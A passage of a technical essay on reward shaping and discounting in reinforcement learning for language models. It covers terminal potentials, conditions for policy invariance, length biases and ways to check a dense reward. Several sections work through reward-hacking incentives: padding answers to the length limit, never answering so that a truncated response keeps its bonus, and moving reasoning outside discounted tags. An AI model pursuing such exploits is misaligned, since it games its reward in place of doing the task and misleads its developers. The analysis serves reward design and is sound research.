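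For language models, the assumption usually concerns near-ties. The choice in the two-route argument is almost always available, because a model can either stop or write a little more and then stop. A small bonus for writing more is safe only if stopping is better by a wide enough margin, and stopping is no better than adding harmless padding.

Bahrpeyma reviews two methods by Forbes and colleagues that go beyond simple potential differences. The first, *generalized reward matching*, allows a bonus to depend on everything that has happened in the episode, but subtracts the whole bonus by the end. The corrections may depend only on bonuses the agent has already received. The second, *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping*, uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the bonus so that worse actions never rank above better ones. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards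 are rare, this method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than training without a bonus. But its guarantee depends on further assumptions about the learning algorithm, including that the algorithm settles only on stable policies.

### Every safe change in one particular task

Ng, Harada and Russell asked which added rewards are safe in all tasks. Skalse and colleagues fixed a single task and found every change to its reward that preserves the set of optimal policies. A new reward $R_2$ does so exactly when there is some function $\Psi$ of the state such that

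$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality if and only if the action was optimal under the original reward. The function $\Psi$ becomes the optimal value function of the new task. A developer could choose it freely, give the originally optimal actions exactly the reward that makes the two sides equal, and give every other action anything less.

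This permits much more than potential-based shaping. Suppose a task consists of one decision, where the right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.5. A bonus of 0.4 for the wrong answer is safe in this sense, because 0.9 is still less than 1. But it shrinks the gap from 0.5 to 0.1, which may be too small for an algorithm to detect from noisy samples. Skalse and colleagues similarly caution that many algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy, so it can be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies. They leave open which reward changes do that.

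Their condition is also hard to use when designing a reward, because checking it requires knowing which actions are optimal, and finding those actions is the purpose of training. A developer can write down a potential without knowing the optimal actions.

The freedom to alter the rewards of inferior actions mostly disappears if training also rewards randomness. Some algorithms add an *entropy* term, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over several actions. The best policy then gives each action a probability that depends on how good it is, so changing the gap between two inferior actions changes the policy too. For this kind of objective with $\gamma$ below 1, Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of change leave the resulting policy the same: potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same.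 In text generation each token leads to exactly one next state, so only potential-based shaping is possible. Even doubling every reward would change the policy, because the entropy term would count for half as much relative to the rewards.

### Choosing a potential

The choice of potential does not affect which policies are optimal, but it can greatly affect how quickly an agent finds one. Ng, Harada and Russell set $\Phi(s)$ to an estimate of $V^*(s)$, the highest expected return available from state $s$.

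If the estimate were perfect, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task would be $V^*(s) - V^*(s) = 0$. The expected shaped reward for an action would then be

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)\big] = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

An optimal action would earn zero reward on average and every other action less, so the agent could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward, without planning ahead. Knox and colleagues summed a learned version of this quantity, and small errors could give loops a positive total reward. Errors do less damage here because a mistaken $\Phi$ still cancels along the trajectory, as long as the developer uses it only through the potential difference.

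The experiments in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* used grid worlds. In one, the agent starts in one corner of a square grid and has to reach the opposite corner. Each step costs 1, and there is no discounting. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so trying to move towards the goal gains roughly 0.8 squares per step. Dividing the remaining distance by 0.8 gives an estimate of the remaining steps, and the potential is minus that estimate:

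$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{distance to the goal}}{0.8}$$

Distance is the number of horizontal and vertical moves to the goal. On a 10-by-10 grid, the starting corner is 18 moves from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. Each successful move towards the goal raises the potential by 1.25. An attempt advances 0.8 squares on average, so the average gain is 1, which cancels the step penalty. Attempts to move towards the goal therefore earn about zero on average and wasteful moves earn less, much as they would with the exact value function. Ng, Harada and Russell also tried half of this potential, $0.5\Phi_0$, which deliberately underestimates the number of steps remaining.

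In a harder version, the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. With $n$ of these five subgoals reached and an estimate of $t$ steps to the goal, the potential is

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

With a fixed $t$, each flag raises the potential by $t/5$, and the agent gets this reward only once per flag because the state records which flags it already has. The formula does not use the flags' locations, and the one-half term presumably allows for an agent that is partway to its next flag. The experiments compared this potential with a more finely tuned estimate. Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials based on distance and subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

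If a correct response earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and there is no discounting, $V^*$ is the highest probability of success achievable from the text so far. With $V^*$ as the potential, a padding step that leaves this probability unchanged gets a shaping reward of zero, and a mistake that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 gets −0.3. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a hard problem, so any practical potential is an approximation.

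The theorem does not predict how much an approximation will help. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for some learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates, which suggests that a poor potential acts like a poor initial guess. Bahrpeyma cites experiments with neural networks by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning, although in theory this only shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

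## The condition at the end of an episode, and what it means for text

The shaping rewards of an episode add up to the boundary term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. An agent does not choose $s_0$, so $\Phi(s_0)$ cannot affect its decisions. But its actions determine the final state $s_T$, and a language model also determines the episode's length $T$. Shaping can therefore favour one ending over another if final states have different potentials.

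Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the consequences. If an episode of $N$ steps has a discounted return of $U$ before shaping, the same cancellation of intermediate potentials gives a shaped return of

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell required the absorbing end state to yield no reward when $\gamma = 1$. Grześ points out that a goal can meet this requirement and still have a nonzero potential, which is included in the shaping reward for the step into the goal.

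### Two goals with different potentials

In Grześ's counterexample, an agent makes one decision from a state with a potential of 0. One action leads to goal 1, which has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000. The other leads to goal 2, which has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The episode ends at either goal, so the shaped returns are

$$\text{goal 1: } 1000\gamma \qquad\qquad \text{goal 2: } 100 + 10\gamma$$

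Goal 2 is better in the original task. With shaping, goal 1 scores higher whenever $990\gamma > 100$, or $\gamma > 10/99$ (about 0.10). At $\gamma = 0.99$, goal 1 scores 990 and goal 2 scores about 110.

Giving no shaping reward for the last move is not enough. Grześ, who had proposed this in earlier work, explains that the states just before the two goals can also have different potentials. If the state before goal 1 has a potential of 1000, the agent collects a shaping reward for reaching it, and no later shaping reward cancels it.

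The problem also affects games with several players. Grześ describes a two-player game that stops after two moves and has one outcome worth −10. Giving that outcome a large enough potential creates a new Nash equilibrium in which both players head for it.

### Zero potential wherever an episode stops

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops. The last shaping reward is then $-\Phi(s_{N-1})$, which offsets any earlier rise or fall in the potential. A state can still keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping.

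Grześ and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* both emphasise that the rule also covers episodes that run out of steps. In text, these are responses that reach the length limit before the model writes an end-of-sequence token. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) accordingly treats a stop token and a full context window as the same kind of absorbing state.

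If a program sets the potential to zero only at an end-of-sequence token, it won't do so for these truncated responses. Suppose the potential is an estimate of the chance of success, there is no discounting, and a truncated response gets an outcome reward of 0. If the estimate is 0.6 when the response reaches the limit, the response gets 0.6 more reward than it should. On a prompt the model would answer correctly only 30% of the time, the model gets more reward on average by writing a promising argument and never giving an answer.

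The error can also have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues describe using their length model, whose output is more negative when more text remains, as a potential. After a natural ending no text remains, so the correct value is zero. At a length limit, however, the model may predict thousands more tokens, and the leftover negative potential penalizes truncation. Bahrpeyma notes that developers have to impose the end condition explicitly on a learned potential, since training does not guarantee it.

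Discounting reduces the error caused by a nonzero potential at the end of an episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, kept the ordinary potential when episodes reached a limit of 324 steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Since $0.99^{324}$ is about 0.04, the leftover potential can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most about 0.08 times the largest potential. At $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models, the leftover potential keeps its full size however long the response is.

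Setting the final potential to zero preserves the optimal policy but can make learning harder. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava and a single gap. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so it raises the potential to zero. Halfway along the route, that step gets a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gets about 0.12. The total shaping reward for an episode is the same either way, so stepping into lava is never the best choice. But when the potential used straight-line distance, deaths in lava more than doubled early in training. Negative potentials in text could also give a model an immediate reward for stopping too soon, before it has learned how much reward it loses by stopping.

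### The case for keeping a final potential

In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) argue that a zero final potential is not always desirable. Suppose the agent earns a reward only for reaching the goal. With final potentials of zero, every failed episode from the same start has the same return, whether the agent stopped beside the goal or never left the start. The agent therefore cannot tell from the returns which failure came closer.

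Their method first solves a simplified version of the task, such as a map in which each room is a single state. It uses the values from that solution as potentials in the full task, and the final state keeps its potential when an episode runs out of time. In a grid world with eight rooms, this produced noticeably better learning than using the same potentials but setting the final one to zero.

Because the shaped reward may now have a different optimum, Cipollone and colleagues train two learners on the same experience. The first learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the second learns from the original reward and supplies the final policy. They prove that the second learner converges to the original optimum if the algorithm is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions another policy chose.

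The same difficulty arises with language models when every sampled response to a hard prompt fails. Undiscounted shaping with a zero final potential adds the same amount to each response's total, so the responses remain tied under an algorithm that compares only totals, such as GRPO. Keeping the final potentials would break the tie in favour of the more promising failures. However, GRPO trains the model on its own responses using the shaped reward, and no separate learner recovers the original optimum, so keeping the final potentials changes the objective.

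### A constant reward goes wrong only at the end

With $\gamma$ below 1, a constant reward $c$ per step is equivalent to shaping with the potential $\Phi = c/(\gamma - 1)$ in every state, so it doesn't change the optimal policy in an endless task. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that earlier work on constant reward shifts overlooked the end condition, and that these shifts can change the optimal policy when the agent can move into a terminal state.

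For example, with $c = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the potential is −2 everywhere. Each ordinary step earns $0.99 \times (-2) + 2 = 0.02$. If the final potential is zero, the last step earns 2 instead, and the discounted bonus is 2 for a response of any length. The final reward of 2 equals the discounted total of earning 0.02 per step forever from that point, so stopping doesn't reduce the bonus.

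Wrongly giving the last step the ordinary reward of 0.02 creates the entire incentive to write more. The discounted bonus becomes $2(1 - 0.99^T)$, which is 0.19 for a response of 10 steps and 1.27 for one of 100.

At $\gamma = 1$ the formula divides by zero, and no potential that is the same in every state produces a constant reward. In text, a potential that counts tokens produces a constant reward instead.

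### In text, every bonus is a difference in potential

The argument from here on, including the proof and the checks, is original and unpublished except where it cites a source.

In a grid world, many routes lead to the same square, so the bonus an agent has collected on arrival depends on its route. In text, the state contains the prompt and every token so far, so only one sequence of choices leads to it. A developer can therefore define

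$$\Phi(\text{prefix}) = \text{the total bonus collected while writing that prefix}$$

with $\Phi(\text{prompt}) = 0$. If the next token earns a bonus of $f$, the total rises by $f$, and without discounting

$$f = \Phi(\text{next prefix}) - \Phi(\text{current prefix})$$

This works for any per-token reward that depends only on the text so far and the next token. For a constant bonus of $c$ per token, $\Phi$ is $c$ times the number of tokens so far. For step scores from a grader, $\Phi$ is the sum of the scores so far. The reward that led the agent to ride its bicycle in circles would also take this form if the state recorded the whole ride.

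Writing a bonus as a difference in potential therefore does not by itself show that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines two token-level reward functions as equivalent if they differ by $\Phi(\text{next}) - \Phi(\text{current})$ for some potential $\Phi$. The definition sets no condition on the final potential, although the paper's theorem about equivalent rewards sets the value of terminal states to zero. Without such a condition, any two reward functions for text would be equivalent, including one that rewards correct answers and one that rewards wrong ones.

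Researchers have met a similar problem outside text. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues found a way to convert any reward that depends on the current state and action into a potential-based form, using potentials that also depend on the action and the time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy.

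For text, the whole condition falls on the end. If the developer simply pays the bonus and stops, the final potential is the total bonus for the response. Call this total $B(y)$ for a complete response $y$. The boundary term is then $B(y) - 0$, and it affects every response equally only if

$$B(y) = K \quad \text{for every complete response } y \text{ to the prompt}$$

Truncated responses count as complete here, because they also end the episode. The constant $K$ can differ between prompts, because the model's outputs do not affect which prompt it gets. A constant bonus of $c$ per token does not meet the condition, because its total, $B(y) = cT$, depends on length.

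This is consistent with the two-route argument for necessity, in which a direct exit and a detour to the same end state had to yield the same total. A model's finished responses are different texts, but the zero-potential rule gives them all the same final potential, which has the same effect as a shared end state.

### Why the totals have to be equal

Equal totals are enough, because if the addition gives every complete response $K$, it raises every policy's expected return by $K$ and leaves their ranking unchanged. *RED* (2024), which redistributes a language model's final reward over its tokens, relies on a more general version of this fact. It cites Arjona-Medina and colleagues, who showed that decision processes with the same returns have the same optimal policies, even if the rewards arrive at different times.

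Equal totals are also necessary for an addition to be safe for every base reward, by the same reasoning as in the two-route argument. Suppose two complete responses have different totals, with $B(y_1) - B(y_2) = \Delta > 0$. If the base reward gives $y_2$ an outcome reward of $\Delta/2$ and every other response zero, the only optimal policy is to write $y_2$. After the addition, $y_1$ earns $\Delta/2$ more than $y_2$, so that policy is no longer optimal.

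The requirement still holds when the base reward is limited to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as long as the addition has to work for every possible grader. One possible grader marks both $y_1$ and $y_2$ correct and everything else wrong. Both responses are optimal under that base reward, but only $y_1$ is optimal after the addition.

Grześ reached a matching result for undiscounted tasks by writing the search for the best policy as a linear program. The potentials of all states except the goals cancel, leaving the potential of each goal times the probability of finishing there. Without further constraints, non-zero goal potentials are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if they are all equal.

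Even when every complete response must receive the same total shaping reward, the developer can choose when to give it. For example, the developer can give 0.3 for a useful step and subtract it later, which may help an algorithm identify which step mattered. But a dense reward that gives well-reasoned responses a higher total than careless ones cannot be policy-invariant for every base reward, however accurate its grader is. It changes the objective by favoring some complete responses over others, and the developer has to justify that change.

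The criterion also applies to agents whose steps are whole turns, provided that the state records the full history, including the environment's replies. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) defines potentials over such histories and requires the terminal potential to be zero. For these agents, equal bonus totals are sufficient but slightly stricter than necessary. If a web page loads or fails by chance, for example, the bonus may differ between the two outcomes as long as its average does not depend on what the agent does. If an agent deletes or summarises its earlier context, more than one path may lead to the same state, but a developer can still compute the bonus total from a complete log.

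### How much room a known base reward leaves

A developer usually knows the base reward, which makes the requirement looser. Suppose that correct responses earn 1, incorrect ones earn 0, there is no discounting, and the model can learn to answer correctly every time. The set of optimal policies then stays exactly the same if and only if

- every correct response has the same bonus total, $K$, and
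- every incorrect response has a bonus total below $K + 1$.

Incorrect responses can therefore have widely varying totals. Keeping the best response a correct one is an even weaker condition, which requires only that the highest bonus total among incorrect responses be less than 1 above the highest among correct responses.

This looser condition protects correctness but not length. Suppose the bonus is 0.00001 per token and the limit is 32,000 tokens. The bonus can add at most 0.32 to a response's reward, so a wrong answer never scores higher than a right one. But correct answers, which all had the same reward before the bonus, now score higher the longer they are, so the optimal policy is to answer correctly and pad the response to the limit.

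In practice, a model cannot reach certainty on every prompt, and the tolerable error depends on the gaps in success rate between the strategies it can learn. In the running example, B's chance of success is 0.1 higher than A's and 0.2 higher than C's. B stays first only if A's expected bonus total exceeds B's by less than 0.1 and C's exceeds B's by less than 0.2. A copy of B with one harmless extra step has the same chance of success as B, so its expected bonus total must not exceed B's.

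*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward that relies on this kind of room. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns 0.8 plus 0.2 times a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of its reasoning. The paper states a theorem that this reward has the same optimal policies as the plain correct-or-incorrect reward, and the proof treats the quality score as a potential.

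However, when the proof adds up the shaping rewards, the quality score of the finished response remains in the sum. This final potential differs between correct responses, so their totals are unequal and the theorem is wrong as stated. (The potential also depends on whether the final answer turns out to be correct, which the text so far does not determine.) The weaker claim that every correct response earns more than every wrong one still holds, because a correct response always earns at least 0.8, but some correct responses now earn more than others.

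Even the weaker claim assumes that the model can learn to be correct every time. Suppose strategy A is correct 80% of the time and strategy B 90%. A's correct responses get a quality score of 0.9 and a reward of 0.98, while B's get a quality score of 0.3 and a reward of 0.86. The expected reward is then $0.8 \times 0.98 = 0.784$ for A and $0.9 \times 0.86 = 0.774$ for B, so the less accurate strategy has the higher expected reward.

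The reward can still be useful. The paper uses it to separate efficient correct solutions from redundant ones, which an invariant reward could not do. In the paper's experiments, training with the quality score raised average accuracy in mathematics and science by about 2 to 4 percentage points over training on correctness alone. These results support the new objective, but they don't show that it preserves the old optimum.

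### The criterion with discounting

With $\gamma$ below 1, any per-token reward in text can still be written as shaping. Let $f_t$ be the bonus at step $t$, and let

$$S_t = f_1 + \gamma f_2 + \dots + \gamma^{t-1} f_t$$

be the discounted bonus so far. Setting $\Phi$ to $S_t/\gamma^t$ after $t$ steps gives

$$\gamma\,\frac{S_t}{\gamma^t} - \frac{S_{t-1}}{\gamma^{t-1}} = \frac{S_t - S_{t-1}}{\gamma^{t-1}} = f_t$$

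The boundary term for a response of $T$ steps is $S_T$, so the discounted bonus totals must be equal across complete responses. The proof of necessity still works if the invented base reward specifies discounted returns instead of outcome rewards. A known base reward leaves less room for these totals to differ in long responses, because a correct answer at step $T$ adds only $\gamma^{T-1}$ to the return.

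Discounting also makes a bonus harder to cancel. Suppose a response earns 0.2 at its first step and loses 0.2 at its last, with $\gamma = 0.99$. After 100 steps, the loss reduces the discounted return by only 0.07, so the response keeps 0.13 of the bonus. After 500 steps, it keeps almost all of it. Subtracting the same amount at the end therefore rewards ending the response later. To cancel the bonus, the last step has to subtract $0.2/\gamma^{T-1}$, which is 0.54 at 100 steps. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and 10,000 tokens, it would have to subtract more than 4,000, which is impractically large for a single token.

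A bounded potential avoids such huge corrections because most of the earlier shaping reward is subtracted before the last step. If the potential rises to 0.2 at the first step and stays there, each later step before the last has a shaping reward of $-0.2(1-\gamma)$, and the last step has a shaping reward of $-0.2$. The discounted total is zero at any length.

These calculations must use the discount factor of the base objective. *Agentic In-Context Learning* states the same requirement for agents. Copying a shaping formula with $\gamma = 0.99$ into an undiscounted objective adds $-0.01\,\Phi(\text{next state})$ at every step that does not end the episode. This penalises each step if the potentials are positive and rewards it if they are negative. In the navigation task of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, an agent that stays at a potential of −1 collects an undiscounted total of 3.24 over 324 steps,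 compared with about 0.1 for a successful episode of 20 steps.

*SHAPE* (2026) uses a similar mismatch to train reasoning models. Its formula multiplies the next potential by a factor that falls as a segment of reasoning gets longer, so a longer segment needs a larger gain in potential to avoid a penalty. *SHAPE* deliberately gives up policy invariance, on the grounds that the original objective ignores how much computation is used and may encourage verbose reasoning.

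### Checking a dense reward

The simplest way to test for equal totals before training is to sample several responses to one prompt, sum only the added rewards for each, discounted as in the base objective, and compare the totals. The sample should include short and long responses, correct and incorrect ones, and one that gives up immediately. The largest difference between two totals is the most that the added rewards can change the comparison between any two sampled responses. If it exceeds the difference between two responses' base returns, the added rewards may have reversed their order.

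A developer can check whether a reward depends on length by adding a step that restates an earlier line of a response, then recomputing the total. The answer is the same, so any change in the total is a reward or penalty for the extra text. With discounting, the developer has to recompute the whole sum, since the new step also delays every later bonus. Totals that rise or fall with length across a sample are also a warning, but they are harder to interpret because length and quality often vary together. Repeating the test with several inserted steps and different kinds of padding is useful because a grader may penalise an exact copy and reward a paraphrase. The test is especially important for process reward models, since developers often add up their step scores.

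Truncated responses need a separate check because they often go through different code. The table shows undiscounted bonus totals for a constant bonus of 0.02 per step and a limit of 1,000 steps, with and without a correction that subtracts the accumulated bonus.

| Scheme | 10 steps, finished | The same response with one redundant step | Cut off at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.20 | 0.22 | 20 |
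| Correction at the end-of-sequence token | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Correction wherever the response stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme in the middle row passes both tests on finished responses, but it lets a model that never stops keep the whole bonus. For agents, the same mistake can occur when an episode ends in a timeout, a crashed tool or a reply that the program cannot parse.

One failed check is enough to show that an addition is not policy-invariant for every base reward. Passing is weaker evidence, because training may produce responses unlike any in the sample. A developer who needs the guarantee can keep a running total of the added rewards and subtract it in the one routine that handles every kind of stop. If the objective discounts rewards, the total should be discounted too, then multiplied by $1/\gamma^{T-1}$ before it is subtracted. This method gives a large negative reward when the response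 ends. An algorithm that estimates credit token by token may at first attribute that penalty to the decision to stop, so smaller subtractions along the way are likely to be easier to learn from.

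## How discounting changes the preferred length

Discounting is part of the base objective, so any preference it creates for short or long responses survives policy-invariant shaping.

### Early successes and late failures

Suppose a response of $T$ steps receives an outcome reward $R$ at its last step and nothing before. Its return is

$$\gamma^{T-1}R$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, every extra step moves the discounted return closer to zero, so correct answers get a higher return when they are short. If a wrong answer has a reward of −1, discounting favors a longer response because it shrinks the penalty. At $\gamma = 0.98$, the return for a wrong answer is −0.94 after 4 steps and −0.56 after 30.

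Discounting has the same effect on the expected return as a random cut-off that ends the response with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step and cancels all later rewards. It therefore favors giving a right answer early, before a cut-off can cancel the reward, and writing for longer when a penalty is expected, because a cut-off may cancel the penalty.

Discounting makes the zero point of the reward scale important. Without discounting, it doesn't matter whether a wrong answer earns 0 or −1, because both scales rank all strategies in the same order. With discounting, a strategy with success probability $p$ and response length $T$ has an expected return of $\gamma^{T-1}(2p-1)$ on the scale from −1 to 1. If $p$ is below one half, this return is negative, and padding raises it toward zero.

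Negative rewards for failure are common. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a missing answer. Discounting those rewards would encourage padding on any prompt that the model answers in the required format but gets right less than a third of the time.

### From ten steps to ten thousand tokens

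If failure earns zero, discounting has these effects on the running example:

| Strategy | Steps | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.800 | 0.776 | 0.753 |
| B | 10 | 0.900 | 0.822 | 0.750 |
| C | 30, mostly padding | 0.700 | 0.523 | 0.390 |

At $\gamma = 0.98$, A narrowly beats B. The two tie when $0.8\gamma^3 = 0.9\gamma^9$, so $\gamma^6 = 8/9$ and $\gamma \approx 0.9806$. In general, $k$ extra steps are worth taking only if they multiply the chance of success by more than $1/\gamma^k$.

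If each step took 50 tokens and the discount applied to every token, the tipping point would be about 0.9996. A discount factor close to 1 can therefore still greatly reduce the return on a long response. The next table shows the return for a correct answer at three lengths, from an easy mathematics problem to a hard competition problem.

| γ per token | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
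|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.007 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.000045 | almost 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 0.99999 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

At $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct answer after 10,000 tokens earns practically the same as a wrong one.

A discount factor that suits length prediction may be useless for rewarding correctness. Zhang and colleagues train a model to predict remaining length and choose $\gamma$ so that $\gamma^L = 0.01$, where $L$ is a length that 99% of responses stay within. If $L$ were 30,000 tokens, $\gamma$ would be about 0.99985. This choice spreads the model's targets over the range of lengths that occur. If the same $\gamma$ were applied to a correctness reward, a correct answer of length $L$ would receive only 1% of its undiscounted reward.

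### Combining a discount with a bonus for each step

A bonus for each step favours long responses and a discount favours short correct ones, so it is tempting to use one to offset the other. With a constant bonus $c$ at every step and an outcome reward $R$ at the last, the return is

$$c\left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\right) + \gamma^{T-1}R \;=\; \frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^T\left(\frac{R}{\gamma} - \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

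Length appears only in $\gamma^T$, which shrinks as the response grows. The return therefore rises with length exactly when the bracket is negative:

$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma} > \frac{R}{\gamma}$$

The left side is the value of collecting the bonus forever. The two effects cancel only if $c = R(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which holds for only one value of $R$.

Suppose a developer sets $\gamma = 0.98$ and picks $c = 0.0204$ so that every correct response returns about 1.02, whatever its length. A wrong response, with $R = 0$, still returns 0.08 after 4 steps, 0.46 after 30 and nearly 1.02 after 1,000. Strategy B, which is right 90% of the time, has an expected return of 0.94, so a model would do better by writing 1,000 steps and never answering.

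With a smaller bonus, the preferred length depends on whether the answer is correct. At $c = 0.01$, the return falls with length if $R$ is above 0.49 and rises if $R$ is below it. Correct answers should therefore be short and wrong ones long, even though wrong answers carry no penalty.

### When the shaping formula uses another discount factor

Shaping rewards cancel only if the shaping formula and the objective use the same $\gamma$. Suppose the objective discounts rewards, but the developer adds plain differences in potential. Each difference splits into two parts:

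$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)}_{\text{correct shaping}} + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

The correct shaping terms cancel over the response, leaving a bonus of $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ at each step. The opposite mismatch, using discounted differences in an undiscounted objective, leaves the per-step penalty already described, which is the same size. In both cases, a negative potential reverses the sign.

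The totals behave differently, however. If the potential is $\phi$ at every state between the prompt and the end, and zero at the end, the leftover bonuses add up to $\phi(1-\gamma^{T-1})$, which never exceeds $\phi$. The leftover charges add up to $\phi(1-\gamma)(T-1)$, which grows in proportion to length. For $\phi = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.98$:

| Steps | Plain differences in a discounted objective | Discounted differences in an undiscounted objective |
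|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 10 | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| 30 | +0.22 | −0.29 |
| 1,000 | +0.50 | −9.99 |

An estimate of the chance of success is a natural choice of potential, but a mismatch between the discounts in the shaping term and the objective can then cancel a discount or create one. Suppose the potential rises at the first step to the strategy's true success probability $p$ and stays there until the response ends. In a discounted objective, plain differences add $p(1-\gamma^{T-1})$ to the expected outcome reward of $p\gamma^{T-1}$, so the sum is $p$ at any length. Apart from the prompt's potential, which is the same for all strategies, A, B and C again return 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. B is therefore best even at $\gamma = 0.98$, and a developer who chose the discount to shorten responses loses that effect.

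In an undiscounted objective, discounted differences with the same potential change the expected return from $p$ to

$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(T-1)\big)$$

At 0.98, A gets 0.752 and B gets 0.738, which are close to their discounted returns. A now scores higher than B, so leaving a factor of 0.98 in the shaping formula has introduced a preference for short answers that the base objective did not have.

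### Discounting that keeps accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues worked out when discounting shortens responses without making them less accurate. Their analysis uses *Blackwell optimality*, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. It may stop being optimal below the threshold.

They assume that the only reward comes when the response ends, that it is exactly 1 or 0, and that the text alone determines which. There is a maximum length $H$, and the set of available policies is finite. Let $p$ be a policy's success probability and $L$ the average length of its successful responses. Expanding the expected return $J_\gamma$ around $\gamma = 1$ gives

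$$J_\gamma = p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big) + \text{error}, \qquad |\text{error}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)(H-2)(1-\gamma)^2$$

When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the term with $L$ is too small to outweigh any difference in $p$, so it matters only between policies with the same $p$. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible success probability and, among policies with that probability, the shortest successful responses.

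The proof that such a policy exists uses the fact that each policy's expected return is a polynomial in $\gamma$. Two different polynomials cross only finitely often, so with finitely many policies there is a last crossing below 1. Between that crossing and 1, the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Discounting shortens responses without reducing accuracy only if the model can learn a strategy that is shorter than the best one and just as accurate. In the running example, the threshold is 0.9806. Above it, B is optimal and still takes ten steps, so discounting doesn't shorten the response. Below it, the optimum moves to A, which is shorter but less accurate. Ayoub and colleagues accordingly say that responses can be shortened without losing accuracy only down to a certain length, which depends on the problem and the model.

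The threshold also differs between prompts. For any finite set of prompts, a single $\gamma$ close enough to 1 works for all of them, but the prompt that needs $\gamma$ closest to 1 determines how small the shared value can be.

The theory assumes a finite set of policies, but a language model can set its token probabilities in infinitely many ways. Ayoub and colleagues therefore apply the theory to the policy they evaluate, which always picks the most probable token. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many such policies. They also prove a bound on how close to 1 the discount factor needs to be, but the bound depends on the number of possible partial responses, which is enormous for text. The error bound for the expansion can also be too large to be informative. It is about 0.5 at a maximum length of 10,000 tokens and $\gamma = 0.9999$. In practice, Ayoub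 and colleagues recommend searching for the smallest $\gamma$ that keeps training accuracy at the undiscounted level.

Their training reward is

$$\gamma^{K}\,r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

where $K$ counts only the tokens between the tags that mark the model's reasoning. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the grader required, or shortened the answer itself by dropping zeros from long integers. They left the formatting reward undiscounted so that the incentive to structure the output would stay the same at every length.

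Exempting part of the response creates a possible loophole, because a model could move its reasoning outside the tags. The results don't suggest this happened on a large scale, since the mean response length fell.

Two further measures kept training stable and the comparison fair. A penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model slowed the changes, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. And because shorter responses provide less text to learn from, the discounted runs sampled more responses where necessary. The main comparison, with and without discounting, came out as follows:

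| Test | Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 217.6 | 170.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125.4 | 108.7 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491.3 | 385.0 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328.4 | 257.7 |

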